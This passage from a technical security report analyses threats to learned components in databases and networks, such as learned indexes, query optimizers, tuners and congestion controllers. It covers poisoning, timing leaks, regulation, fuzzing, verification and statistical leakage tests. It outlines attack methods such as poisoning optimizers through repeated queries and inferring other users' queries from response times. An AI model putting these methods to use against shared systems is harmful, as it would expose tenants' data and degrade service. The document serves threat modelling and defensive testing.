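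A pathological workload could qualify for a CVE identifier, because the hash-collision flaws of 2011 received them and the memory attack on ALEX closely resembles those flaws. Timing leaks can qualify too, as the variants of Spectre did.

A leak through a query optimizer would be easier to dispute. The vendor could argue that a repeated query is supposed to run faster and that it never promised the product would hide response times. Since the vendor is often also the assigner, much would depend on whether the product's security requirements mention such leaks.

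Flaws with a more familiar effect can get a CVE more easily. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) studied how popular machine-learning software opens model files. They found six previously unknown vulnerabilities that let a malicious file run any code on the victim's computer. Some became the first CVEs for the "safe mode" of Keras, a widely used library. They had found remarkably few earlier CVEs for this kind of loading mechanism, and the small number for learned components might likewise mean only that few people have looked for vulnerabilities.

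A fix is harder to define when the flaw is in a trained model. The SSDF draft (Booth et al.) recommends that security advisories explain how customers can find vulnerable copies of the software and what a patch changes. This works for ALEX's splitting rule, which is the same in every copy of a given version. But two customers can run the same version when only one has a poisoned model, so an advisory can't identify the affected copies by version. Retraining on clean data would help the affected customer, but the attacker could poison the model again.

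A vendor could instead treat the ability to poison the model as the vulnerability, which would then affect every installation. The fix would be a design change or a setting that stops tenants from sharing a model. The SSDF also allows a temporary workaround or a documented decision to accept the risk. Whatever the vendor chooses, it should repeat the security tests, since the researchers who patched ALEX against memory exhaustion could still make it extremely slow.

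If the software runs only in the provider's cloud, the provider can fix a weakness itself and may publish nothing about it. Outsiders would then have no record that the weakness existed.

### What European law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers hardware and software products on the EU market, including commercial databases, whether or not their indexes are learned. It generally does not cover a service that runs purely in the cloud, unless the service is the remote part of a product. SQL Server would therefore be covered as a product, but BigQuery probably would not.

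Article 13 requires manufacturers to assess their products' cybersecurity risks, apply the results from planning through maintenance, and update the assessment as appropriate while they support the product. Annex I includes requirements to protect data confidentiality and resist denial-of-service attacks. These duties apply from 11 December 2027. They are broad enough to cover a timing leak or a memory attack, but they do not explicitly require manufacturers to look for either in a learned component.

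The reporting duties in Article 14 began earlier, on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send the authorities a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. A timing attack may leave no such evidence, in which case the manufacturer would not have to report it under these rules.

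The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, contains more specific security rules but applies them to fewer systems. Under Article 15, high-risk AI systems must, where appropriate, resist data poisoning, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. High-risk systems include safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure. A safety component either performs a safety function or endangers people or property when it fails, so a model that only makes a database faster would rarely qualify.

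Some learned components may not count as AI systems under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's guidelines from February 2025 give examples of systems outside the definition, including one that uses machine learning to predict network traffic and allocate a satellite's bandwidth. Learned components in infrastructure software do similar work.

### The remaining gaps

| Process step | Existing requirement | Remaining gap |
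|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Document security requirements and keep them current (SSDF PO.1.2; SDL) | No prompt to limit one tenant's influence on another; retraining does not trigger a review |
| Threat modelling | Model the risks (PW.1.1); draw data flows and update the threat model when the software changes (SDL) | Diagrams can omit the path from past requests to future behaviour, and response time is not a data flow |
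| Design review | Independent check against requirements and known risks (PW.2.1) | The reviewer may inherit omissions from both |
| Code review | Review human-readable code (PW.7) | Fitted parameters reveal little to a reader |
| Protection of code and models | Restrict access (PS.1.1); protect weights and training data like source code (SDL for AI) | Tenants can change the model through permitted requests |
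| Security testing | Fuzz and penetration tests; repeat tests for reported flaws (PW.8) | Harmful requests can be valid, and their effect may appear only in combination |
| Release | Staged release and rollback (PS.4); new tests after a major update (ETSI) | Approval covers a build, not later retraining; rollback may leave harmful data in place |
| Vulnerability response | Investigate, fix and publish advisories (RV.1 and RV.2); CVE identifiers | A version number does not identify a poisoned model, and retraining may not remove the weakness |
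| Legal duties | Risk assessment and reports of active exploitation (Cyber Resilience Act) | No specific check for learned components; timing attacks may leave no evidence to report |

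## What should a threat model of a learned component contain?

Schuster and colleagues designed a method for finding the paths that a conventional threat model can omit. It starts from the learned model and works outwards to the people the model could harm. Reviewers have to apply the method by hand and need to know both machine learning and the system under review.

### Three steps from the model to the harm

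In the first step, the team lists what the model changes: every information flow it adds, and every worst-case bound that the conventional version had and the learned version lacks. In the second, the team checks which attacks on the model are possible in principle:

| Attack on the model | Precondition |
|---|---|
| Adversarial input | An attacker's input can influence the prediction, or crafted inputs can make the model fail badly |
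| Data poisoning | The attacker can influence the training data, and bad data can push predictions far off |
| Training-data leakage | The training data influences the model's output |

In the third step, the team follows each possible attack through the rest of the system. It works out who could carry out the attack, what access they would need, and whether the attack would harm availability or confidentiality.

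Take workload forecasting, in which a database predicts its next queries from recent ones and prepares for them. If the model expects heavy use of a certain column, the database may build a temporary index on that column. This adds an information flow:

other users' queries → forecast → temporary index → attacker's waiting time.

The precondition for leakage holds because past queries influence the forecast, and the precondition for poisoning holds because any user can submit queries. For the third step, Schuster and colleagues describe an attacker who keeps querying one column and notices when the answers arrive faster. Suppose such a query takes two seconds without the index and 20 milliseconds with it. In the hospital database, a speedup on the column for staff drug tests would suggest that somebody is looking up many of them. The inference isn't certain, since an administrator might have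 built the index for another reason. The same employee could also poison the forecast by sending many queries on columns nobody else uses, making the database waste memory on useless indexes.

### Users and outsiders

Schuster and colleagues distinguish five types of attacker. Three are ordinary users who share the system with the victim, and two are outsiders who cannot send requests.

| Attacker | What they do | Harm |
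|---|---|---|
| User who poisons | Sends requests that change how the system behaves later | Availability |
| User who crafts inputs | Sends requests that cause large prediction errors at once | Availability |
| User who times requests | Infers protected information from response times | Confidentiality |
| Outsider who tampers | Distorts the training or the measurements the component learns from | Availability |
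| Outsider who observes a side channel | Infers facts about the training data from indirect effects, such as activity on a shared processor | Confidentiality |

These labels overlap. Schuster and colleagues call their memory attack on ALEX poisoning, whereas Sato and colleagues distinguish such attacks from their own poisoning attack, in which the malicious keys arrive before the operator builds the index. The timing matters more than the label, since in Jue's tests insertions during operation slowed ALEX far more than earlier poisoning did. A threat model should therefore record when the attacker can act.

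Schuster and colleagues also assume that outsiders can tamper wherever users can poison, and can observe side channels wherever users can time requests. This is a prudent starting point, but a provider may serve thousands of customers and give nobody else access to the machine, so the team still has to name an outsider who could reach it.

### Why the usual attacker fits badly

Research on attacking machine learning often assumes that the attacker can send inputs to a model and read its predictions. A tenant of a database that uses a learned index sees the record a query returns, but not the position the index predicted for it. Standard techniques that estimate gradients from a model's outputs, or train a copy on them, therefore don't apply directly.

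An attacker can sometimes infer a model's output without seeing it. To attack Bao, Schuster and colleagues measured how long each candidate plan took for a given query, and could then usually tell from the run time which plan Bao had chosen. A team that writes "users cannot see the model's output" in its threat model should check whether users can infer it.

The attacker also controls the model's inputs only indirectly. Bao's neural network, for example, receives query plans rather than the user's query. An attacker who has calculated a damaging input for the network must still find a query that produces it, and there may be none.

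The third difference is how much control the attacker has over the reward, the measurement a component uses to learn whether its decision was good. Most poisoning research lets the attacker change the labels in the training data, such as by marking spam as legitimate mail. Studies of models that learn from rewards typically let the attacker set the reward freely. Bao, however, measures run times itself, so an attacker who wants a good plan to look bad has to make it run slowly. Some other optimizers build a plan one join at a time and measure only the total run time, so an attacker who slows the whole plan has little control over which join the model associates with the delay.

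But an attacker can do damage without falsifying any measurement. Bao retrains on its most recent queries, and Schuster and colleagues used a training set of 100 queries. A user who sent the same query 100 times in a row would fill that set, leaving no one else's queries for the model to learn from. Schuster and colleagues thought this outcome was so clear from Bao's design that they tested the timing attack instead. They also say that poisoning by attackers with such limited control is realistic and has been studied too little.

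### Nine classes of learned system

Schuster and colleagues applied their method to nine classes of learned system. "Yes" in the table means they judged that machine learning makes the attack more likely than against a conventional version.

| Class | Adversarial inputs | Timing | Side channels | Poisoning | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query optimization | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Index structures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
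| Configuration tuning | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Workload forecasting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Job scheduling | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network routing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Memory prefetching | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Performance prediction (how much time or memory a task will need) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Memory management within one program | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |

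They marked 39 of the 45 combinations. They excluded adversarial inputs for query optimizers and job schedulers because an attacker can overload these systems without fooling the model, by submitting genuinely demanding work. For configuration tuning, they argue that automatically chosen settings are unlikely to be less robust than an administrator's. They excluded three combinations for memory management because it has a single user.

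The first exclusion depends on how the provider limits its customers. Suppose a database rejects any query that its optimizer predicts will run for more than a minute. An attacker can no longer submit an obviously slow query, so a query whose running time the model underestimates becomes valuable. A team with such a limit should put adversarial inputs back in scope.

Most of the marks are also reasoned judgements. Schuster and colleagues discuss five of the nine classes in detail and built attacks on two, query optimizers and indexes. A table with so few gaps is a useful checklist, but it gives a team little help deciding what to examine first.

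### When another process distorts the tuning

A database has hundreds of settings, such as the size of its memory cache and how often it writes data to storage. An automatic tuner picks a combination, runs a workload, measures the speed and uses the result to pick the next combination. The best settings depend on the stored data, the workload and the machine. The data and the workload come from users, who could poison a shared tuner or learn about one another through it.

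Schuster and colleagues consider tampering with the tuning machine potentially more dangerous. In their example, another process on that machine deliberately takes up memory while the tuner is working. Suppose the database normally handles 1,000 requests a second with a large cache and 900 with a small one. When little memory is free, it handles only 700 with the large cache, so the tuner picks the small one. The process can then stop, but the database stays 10% slower than it could be until somebody tunes it again.

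The tuner is designed to adapt to the machine it measures, and this form of tampering exploits that behavior. Searching the tuner's code for the kind of bug that traditional tampering exploits would therefore not reveal the problem.

Even accidental interference can mislead a tuner. Freischuetz, Kroth and Kanellis (2025), in *TUNA*, tuned PostgreSQL on isolated machines and multiplied each measured speed P by a random factor before reporting it to the tuner:

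P* = P × Δ, where Δ follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ.

To reach the same speed, the tuner needed 40 trials without noise and 100 trials with σ = 5%. With σ = 10%, it needed 4.35 times as many trials as without noise.

They also measured more than 43,000 virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud over 68 weeks. Processor and disk speeds varied by less than 1%, but memory varied by about 5%, processor caches by 9% and operating-system functions by 14%. When they tuned PostgreSQL in this cloud, up to 63.3% of the settings that had looked best could lose at least 30% of their speed when deployed.

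None of these experiments involved an attacker. Random noise tends to cancel out over repeated trials, whereas an attacker can push every measurement in the same direction. The results suggest that a small disturbance is enough to matter, but they do not show how precisely an attacker could steer the tuner. They also give some reason to doubt that tuned settings are as robust as those an administrator chooses, although an administrator who tests on a single machine could make the same mistake.

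A threat model should also state where tuning happens. Freischuetz and colleagues report that support teams and customers generally prefer to begin with offline tuning, which runs on separate test machines. An attacker would have to reach one of those machines or share its hardware to affect the measurements. Online tuning learns from the live system, where every tenant's workload can affect them.

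### Why a single-user component carries less risk

Some researchers use machine learning to manage memory within a single program. One design predicts how long each object will stay in use and puts objects with similar lifetimes on the same page, so that whole pages become free at once. Other designs determine when to run garbage collection, which reclaims memory the program no longer needs.

The model adds an information flow in these designs too. Conventional garbage collectors don't adapt to a particular program, whereas a learned one can use details such as which part of the code requested the memory. But the model is trained on the program's own past runs and serves only that program. Because no other user shares the model, timing and poisoning attacks are much less likely.

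Outsiders remain a concern because another process on the machine can detect garbage collection from its use of processor time and memory. That process can also distort the signals the model learns from by consuming resources itself. Schuster and colleagues expect such attackers to need detailed knowledge of the victim's software.

A component with one user in this sense may still serve many people. Maas and colleagues, for example, designed their memory allocator for server programs. If visitors' requests determine when a web server allocates memory, and its operator trains the allocator on recordings of real traffic, visitors influence the model. The team should therefore ask who influences the program as well as who owns it.

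### What the three steps leave out

Schuster and colleagues exclude attacks on the supply of models because attackers can tamper with any software before delivery. That is reasonable for a study of the risks that learning adds, but a product team must also protect itself against malicious model files. This risk is small if the team fits a few straight lines to its own keys and larger if it downloads a trained neural network.

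Such a file can attack the computer that opens it, as the flaws in Keras showed. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that monitors what a model does to the host while it loads, trains or makes predictions. The paper reports no false alarms and no missed attacks in tests on 77,974 public models and 31 demonstration attacks, but it excludes attacks on predictions. A model whose maker had altered its weights to pick slow query plans would do nothing unusual to the host, so the team's threat model needs separate entries for attacks on the host and attacks on predictions.

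The second omission is interaction between learned components, which Schuster and colleagues mention but do not analyse. Suppose an attacker poisons a workload forecaster so that the database removes a useful temporary index. Some query plans then run more slowly, and a learned optimizer that records their run times starts to avoid them. When the index returns, the optimizer may still avoid those plans until it gathers new evidence. Separate reviews of the forecaster and the optimizer could both miss this sequence.

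Schuster and colleagues also omit integrity, considering only harm to availability and confidentiality. This is appropriate for an index that always checks its prediction against the stored keys, but a configuration tuner can change more than speed. *Why Database Manuals Are Not Enough* (2026), a paper on automatic tuning, explains that settings often switch features on or off and so determine which code runs.

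For example, a tuner rewarded only for speed may set a database to write to storage less often. If the database confirms 5,000 transactions a second but writes to storage once a second, a power failure could destroy up to 5,000 confirmed transactions. An attacker might encourage this choice by sending many small changes during tuning, which would make frequent writing look slow.

Finally, the three steps do not cover the effect of a guardrail, a runtime check on a learned component that triggers a corrective action. Suppose a guardrail stops any query plan that runs longer than ten seconds and switches to a conventional one. If the optimizer records ten seconds for every stopped plan, it cannot learn which would have taken eleven seconds and which an hour. Users may also detect the switch through their response times, which creates a new information flow.

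An attacker can adapt to the guardrail as well. Schuster and colleagues considered blocking any user whose insertions cause too many splits in ALEX, but requests to an index usually don't identify the user who sent them. Even if they did, the attacker could stay just below the limit, mix in ordinary requests or open a second account.

### A general method for comparison

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, offer a method for ranking attacks on any machine-learning system. The system's owner chooses one type of attacker and answers 33 questions about the system, the attacker's opportunities and the harm that each kind of attack would cause. Software then combines the answers with success rates from published studies:

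likelihood = feasibility × success rate

risk = 10 × likelihood × impact, up to a maximum of 10.

Feasibility is a rescaled product of up to 18 factors, such as how easily the attacker can change the training data. FRAME also combines the likelihoods of digital and physical versions of an attack. (The paper's printed impact formula gives a lower score for greater harm, contrary to its own description, so a team should check the calculation before relying on it.)

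The method has advantages over the three steps. It covers integrity, doesn't require a specialist in attacks on machine learning, and produces a ranking. It also requires owners to state how often the model retrains and what the attacker knows about it.

But FRAME could miss the leak from Bao. An owner could truthfully answer "none" to the question about what feedback users receive from the model, because the database never displays Bao's predictions. All the attacks in FRAME for discovering whether something was in the training data require such feedback, so that answer multiplies their risk by zero. Another question covers whether attackers can measure response times, but FRAME links those measurements only to attacks on availability. An owner who realizes that run times reveal Bao's chosen plan might select "decision-based" feedback instead, so two teams could give the same leak very different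 scores.

The published success rates are a second limitation. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications in FRAME's dataset, and only 4% of the recorded attacks target availability. Where the dataset has no close match, the software uses less similar studies, whose results may have little relevance to a database index.

Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six real systems. Two of them resemble learned components in infrastructure software: one steers traffic in a radio network, and the other directs a satellite's beams. Three specialists rated the accuracy of FRAME's rankings nine out of ten on average. However, they saw each ranking before they judged it, and agreeing with a plausible list is easier than producing the same list independently.

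For systems with several models, Shapira and colleagues suggest scoring each model separately and merging the lists, but this would again miss the interaction between the forecaster and the optimizer. A team could instead use the three steps to find possible attacks, then use FRAME's questions about access and knowledge to decide which to examine first.

### A one-page template

The fields below combine the three steps with the four omissions and FRAME's questions about the attacker. The combination is untested, so a team will probably need to adapt it.

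| Field | Question |
|---|---|
| Decision | What does the model decide, and what would a conventional algorithm do instead? |
| People affected | Who uses or influences the system, and which of them need not trust one another? |
| Protected assets | Which records, past queries, data patterns, response times and resources need protection? |
| Model inputs | What does the model receive when it makes a prediction, and who can influence it? |
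| Training data and reward | What does the model learn from, who supplies it, and who can distort the measurements? |
| Learning schedule | When and where does the model learn, and what triggers retraining? |
| Origin | Who supplied the model and the software that loads it, and who can alter either? |
| Added information flows | Whose past data or requests can now affect what someone else observes? |
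| Lost bounds | What is the most time and memory each operation can take, with and without the model? |
| Correctness | Can a prediction change an answer, lose data, miss a deadline or weaken a protection? |
| Attackers | Which users could poison, craft inputs or time requests, and which outsiders could tamper or observe? |
| Attacker's resources | What access, knowledge, time and number of requests would each attacker need? |
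| Time of attack | Can the attacker act before training, during operation or both? |
| Possible attacks | Which preconditions for adversarial inputs, poisoning and leakage hold? |
| Harm | What would each attack do to the whole system, and could the attacker do the same without the model? |
| Other learned components | Which other models use this one's output or learn from its effects? |
| Guardrail and fallback | What triggers them, who can influence or notice the switch, and what does the model learn meanwhile? |
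| Exclusions | Which attacks are out of scope, why, and who accepted the remaining risk? |
| Next review | Which changes to the model, its data, its users or its purpose require a new analysis? |

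## How can a learned component be tested against an attacker?

A threat model lists attacks that might work. To find out which ones do, a team can search for the requests a component handles worst, use a solver to prove that its model never breaks a stated rule, or measure whether one user's requests can reveal another user's requests. Researchers built many of these tools to study performance or reliability, so a security team often has to add an attacker model to them.

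### Complexity fuzzing

Ordinary fuzz testing mainly looks for inputs that crash a program, while complexity fuzzing looks for inputs that make it do too much work. *SlowFuzz* (Petsios et al., 2017) describes a tool that changes a sample input at random, runs the program, and keeps the new input if the program did more work than before. After many rounds, the remaining inputs can take a great deal of work to process.

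Their example is a version of quicksort, a common sorting method, that is slowest on lists already in order. The list 8, 5, 3, 7, 9 makes it execute 37 lines of code. Changing the 8 to a 1 raises the count to 52, so the tool keeps that list and changes it again, eventually reaching a fully sorted list such as 1, 5, 6, 7, 9. The tool works without any information about sorting. It counts executed instructions instead of measuring time because other programs on the same processor can change the run time.

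SlowFuzz found an input that slowed the decompression program bzip2 by a factor of 300. It also found keys that collide in PHP's hash table, the type of weakness behind the 2011 attacks. A search like this can get stuck when no small change to the current input slows the program further. *PerfFuzz* (2018) describes a tool that avoids some of these cases by looking for inputs that stress different parts of the program. Its inputs ran the busiest branch 5 to 69 times as often as inputs from earlier work did. *HotFuzz* (2022) describes reporting previously unknown complexity flaws to vendors and receiving confirmation from IBM and Oracle.

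A team that fuzzes a learned component has to run the whole system, because the extra work caused by a wrong prediction appears in the conventional code that corrects it. A neural network does nearly the same arithmetic on every input, so the instruction count inside the model barely changes. For an index like ALEX, the fuzzer should generate sequences of insertions and try to maximize peak memory. It might still miss the known attack, because memory may hardly change until a node fills up, which gives the search few small improvements to follow.

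### Searching for the largest performance gap

A slow request does not prove that a learned component made a bad decision, since some queries are slow under any plan. A more useful quantity to maximize is the performance gap. For an input I, it is

gap(I) = quality of the baseline's decision − quality of the component's decision.

A tester can measure the system's total loss by using the best possible decision as the baseline. To measure how much of that loss the model introduced, the tester can instead use the conventional algorithm that the component replaced.

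Namyar, Arzani and colleagues developed this method for hand-written rules in *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (2023). Their tool, MetaOpt, combines mathematical descriptions of a rule and its baseline into one optimization problem and passes it to a standard solver. They applied it to demand pinning, a rule Microsoft uses on its wide-area network. Demand pinning sends every small traffic flow along its shortest path and then optimizes the routes of the large flows.

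In a small example, the links from node 1 to node 2 and from node 2 to node 3 can each carry 100 units. A longer route from node 1 to node 3 can carry 50. The rule treats any flow of up to 50 units as small.

| Flow | Units requested | Units carried by demand pinning | Units carried by the best routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 50 | 50, through node 2 | 50, by the detour |
| 1 to 2 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
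| 2 to 3 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 250 | 150 | 250 |

The gap is 100 units, or 40% of the best total. If each flow belongs to a different customer, the customer who sends 50 units from node 1 to node 3 halves what the other two can send.

On a large network, MetaOpt found traffic for which demand pinning carried less than the best routing, a gap equal to 33.9% of the network's total capacity. For another hand-written rule, the gap was 20%. Both gaps shrank by less than 1% when Namyar and colleagues allowed only realistic traffic, in which few pairs of places communicate. The researchers saw from the bad inputs that demand pinning did badly when small flows travelled a long way, so they pinned only flows with short paths and reduced the gap by a factor of 12.5. Hand-written rules can therefore have large gaps too, so a fair test of a learned component should include the conventional version.

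MetaOpt needs a precise description of the algorithm, which is hard to write for many learned components. *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control* (Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) presents LENS, which only needs to run the component and score its decisions. LENS uses reinforcement learning, a method that learns from rewards. It edits a valid input, runs both the component and an optimal solver on it, and receives the gap between their scores as its reward. Once it finds a promising pattern, it holds the parts of the input that matter most constant and keeps adjusting the rest.

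The researchers tested two learned traffic controllers, LMTE and Teal, on the layout of Google's B4 network. Both had exceeded 99.5% accuracy on test traffic. The gaps below are shares of total link capacity.

| Controller | Method | Largest gap, any traffic | Largest gap, limited traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMTE | Language model with specially trained layers | 57.51% | 15.4% |
| Teal | Graph neural network followed by a repair step | 64.70% | 9.4% |

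For LMTE, "limited" meant that no single flow could exceed the largest flow in the training data, and no total could exceed the largest total. In a third test, a learned scheduler for graphics processors lost at most 4 units of throughput on its test set, but LENS found inputs close to the training data that made the scheduler lose more than 100.

Which column matters for security depends on what the attacker controls. Limits based on past traffic suit an operator who wants to know how badly the component could perform under ordinary traffic, but an attacker has no reason to stay within them. However, LENS can change every flow in the network, while a tenant can change only its own. A security team could fix the other tenants' traffic at recorded values and let the search edit one tenant's flows within that tenant's quota. The team should also measure the loss for each of the other tenants,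 since a total gap of 9.4% could fall entirely on one of them.

LENS searches for a single bad traffic pattern. A learned controller that reacts to a live network also needs tests with traffic that changes over time, because each decision affects the measurements used for the next one. Alizadeh and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Gilad and others that used reinforcement learning to generate adversarial inputs for such controllers. They note that the study did not address problems with as many inputs and constraints as their own.

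### Proving a property of a learned model

Formal verification covers all inputs in a stated range, whereas a search tries only some. The team writes a condition on the inputs and a rule for the output, and a solver looks for an input that meets the condition but breaks the rule. Any such input is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the rule holds for that model on every input that meets the condition.

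Many verifiers calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a team wants to prove that the refitted line from the ten-key table,

position = 0.126 × key + 1.10,

is never more than 2.5 positions wrong for the keys from 10 to 14. Over that range, the line gives positions between 2.36 and 2.86, while the true positions run from 0 to 4. Comparing only the two ranges, the verifier has to allow for an error of 2.86, so the proof fails. The rule is in fact true, because the largest error is 2.36, at key 10. If the verifier splits the keys into two groups, the proof succeeds:

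| Keys | Predicted positions | True positions | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 11 | 2.36 to 2.49 | 0 to 1 | 2.49 |
| 12 to 14 | 2.61 to 2.86 | 2 to 4 | 1.39 |

A failed proof of this kind therefore doesn't show that the model is unsafe. Smaller pieces give tighter results but take longer to check.

An annual competition for verification tools includes small networks from infrastructure software. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists eleven: two for learned indexes, four for cardinality estimation and five for choosing video quality. For the indexes, the tools check whether the prediction error stays within a bound. For the other networks, they also check whether a larger input produces a larger output. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes this property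 as required in both cardinality estimation and video quality selection. For example, a cardinality estimator should not predict fewer rows when a query covers a wider range of dates.

Controllers are harder to verify because they make a series of decisions. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) examines Aurora, a congestion controller that decides how fast a computer sends data into a network. Aurora's model has 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 48 neurons. The researchers asked whether Aurora always eventually raises its sending rate if the network stays in excellent condition. Their tool proved within seconds that, under this condition, Aurora cannot make two decisions in a row without raising the rate, so the property holds for runs of any length.

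To prove the opposite rule, that Aurora eventually slows down on a poor network, the tool had to rule out five bad decisions in a row, which took about 4.5 hours on a six-core desktop computer. The tool needs one copy of the model for each decision, and its running time can grow exponentially with the number of copies.

A third rule turned out to be false. An earlier study had found that Aurora sometimes lowers its rate even when conditions are excellent. Amir and colleagues then used the solver to find a limit on how large that drop can be. The limit may be more useful to an operator than knowing only that the rule fails, because a small drop in rate may be acceptable.

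Amir and colleagues reported in 2021 that verification tools could not handle industrial networks with millions of parameters. Learned components in infrastructure software are often much smaller, so the bigger obstacle may be a shortage of people who can write the rules to check them against. *AutoSpec* (2024) identifies the need for human-written specifications as a limit on current methods and proposes generating them from data. But rules taken from normal data describe normal behaviour, so a security reviewer would still have to add what an attacker must not be able to cause.

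### Training a controller to satisfy a property

If a proof fails, a team can retrain the model, but the new model may fail too. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) puts the verifier into the training process instead. The system, later renamed Canopy, builds on Orca, a learned congestion controller that adjusts the sending window, which is the amount of data a sender may have in transit. Orca takes the window chosen by a conventional algorithm and multiplies it by a factor between a quarter and four.

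For performance, the researchers wanted Orca never to enlarge the window when recent delays are long, or shrink it when they are short. For robustness, they wanted an error of up to 5% in the measured delay to change the window by at most 1%. Random errors of that size had caused the original Orca to leave much of a link unused.

At each training step, the verifier calculates the range of windows the model could choose and the share of that range that the rule allows. The training reward then becomes

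(1 − λ) × usual performance reward + λ × verifier's score.

λ sets the balance between ordinary performance and the rules, from 0 (performance only) to 1 (rules only). Yang and colleagues got their best results with λ = 0.25. Their model has two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, compared with Aurora's 48 neurons.

| Rule | Share of decisions proved to follow the rule | Comparison with Orca |
|---|---|---|
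| Long delays: do not enlarge the window | 50–66% | 2.2 to 3.6 times Orca's share |
| Short delays: do not shrink the window | 62–71% | 1.8 to 6.5 times Orca's share |
| Small measurement errors: change the window by at most 1% | 44–70% | Orca's share was below 5% |

The model trained on the performance rules also had up to 78% shorter delays than Orca in the slowest 5% of cases, with similar bandwidth use.

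These are large improvements, but the verifier could not prove the rules for roughly a third to a half of all decisions. Some of those decisions may follow the rule anyway, as in the ten-key example, but an attacker who shares the link could try to create the conditions that lead to the ones that don't. The successful proofs are also limited, because the verifier varies only the delay and keeps other measurements, such as throughput and packet loss, at the values observed in that run. An attacker can change several of these at once and can easily cause delays to vary by more than 5%.

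None of these proofs would reveal the leak in Bao. The solver receives one finished model, but the leak depends on how that model would have differed if another user had not sent a query. Finding the leak requires a test that compares the two models.

### Testing for leaks

A team can test whether an optimizer reveals a past query by training many copies of it, half with the query in the training data and half without. The team then sends the query to every copy and compares the two groups' response times. It should draw the rest of the training data at random for each copy, so that the result does not depend on one training set.

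Schuster and colleagues used this design for their attack on Bao. For each of 167 complex queries, they replaced one of 100 training queries with the target, trained Bao with and without the change, and repeated the procedure 50 times. In a separate comparison, many queries ran much faster when Bao had trained on them, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers switched off Bao's learning. That control rules out ordinary caching as the main cause, and any leakage test should include a similar control.

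The team also needs a statistical test, because response times vary by chance. A permutation test is simple and makes few assumptions. Suppose four copies trained with the query all respond faster than four copies trained without it. There are 70 ways to divide eight response times into two groups of four, and only one puts the four fastest in the first group. If the query made no difference, the probability of this result would be 1/70, or about 1.4%.

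Testing many queries raises the chance of false alarms. With a threshold of 5%, a system that leaks nothing would still produce about eight alarms in 167 tests. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.03% here. With four copies of each kind, a test can never produce a probability that low, so the team would need more copies.

A significant difference shows that a leak exists but not how useful it is to an attacker. To assess usefulness, Schuster and colleagues measured precision, the share of positive results that are correct, and recall, the share of queries in the training data that the attack detects. For 25% of the target queries, a positive result was correct more than 90% of the time. Average recall for those queries was 24%, so the attack would usually miss them when they were in the training data.

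Each of these precision figures is for the plan that identified the query most reliably. A team using this method should choose the plan from one set of runs and measure its precision on another. Otherwise, a plan that Bao happened to pick once with the query, and never without it, would appear to have a precision of 100%.

The test design must change for the PGM-index, where the secret is the general shape of other users' keys. The team can give the other users regular keys in half the copies and irregular keys in the rest, then time the same lookups of the attacker's own keys in every copy.

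### What a positive result tells an attacker

Precision depends on how often the query being tested was in the training data. In the experiment on Bao, it was there half the time, but in a real database most of the queries an attacker might ask about were probably never run.

Suppose a test has 90% precision when both cases are equally common. It then gives nine correct positives for every false one, so its likelihood ratio is 9: a positive result is nine times as likely if the query was run as if it was not. To apply the test elsewhere, multiply the odds before the test by this ratio. If only 1% of the candidate queries were run, the odds are 1 to 99, and a positive result changes them to

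9 to 99, or a probability of 9/108 ≈ 8%.

Counting queries gives the same result. If 100 of 10,000 candidate queries were run and recall is 24%, the test flags 24 of those 100. Its false alarm rate is one ninth of 24%, or 2.67%, so it also flags 264 of the 9,900 queries that were not run. Only 24 of the 288 flagged queries were run.

| Probability before the test | Probability after a positive result |
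|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 50% | 90% |

An attacker's initial guess often has more than a 1% chance of being right. The hospital employee may know that a colleague is treating a certain patient and suspect one of two diagnoses. Many applications also build their queries from a few templates, which shortens the list of candidates. But an attacker who already knows that a job runs every night learns little from confirming it.

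Repeated tests can also make up for a low starting probability. If the colleague runs the query regularly and Bao retrains in between, each retraining gives the attacker another chance. Three positive results with a ratio of 9 each would raise 1% to 88%, if the results are independent. Timing the query again without retraining does not count as a new result, because the model may make the same choice again.

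Teams should therefore report recall and the false alarm rate along with precision, so that someone who knows the deployment can work out what an attacker would learn there. Even a precision of 8% may be serious, because the test has narrowed 10,000 candidates to 288, which the attacker can investigate by other means.

### Testing for poisoning under realistic limits

The easiest way to test for data poisoning is to write harmful records straight into the training data. This shows how sensitive the model is to them, but it bypasses the system's interface, quotas and checks. A realistic test gives the attacker an ordinary account and lets the system collect its own training data. In a test of Bao, the attacker would put real load on the server to slow down a good plan. In a test of QO-Advisor, the attacker would submit harmful jobs for the daily pipeline to process.

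Tests also vary in what the attacker knows. Sato and colleagues let their attacker see every legitimate key, to measure the PGM-index's own sensitivity apart from any deployment's protections. They also kept the malicious keys between the smallest and largest legitimate ones, since an operator could easily spot and remove keys outside that range.

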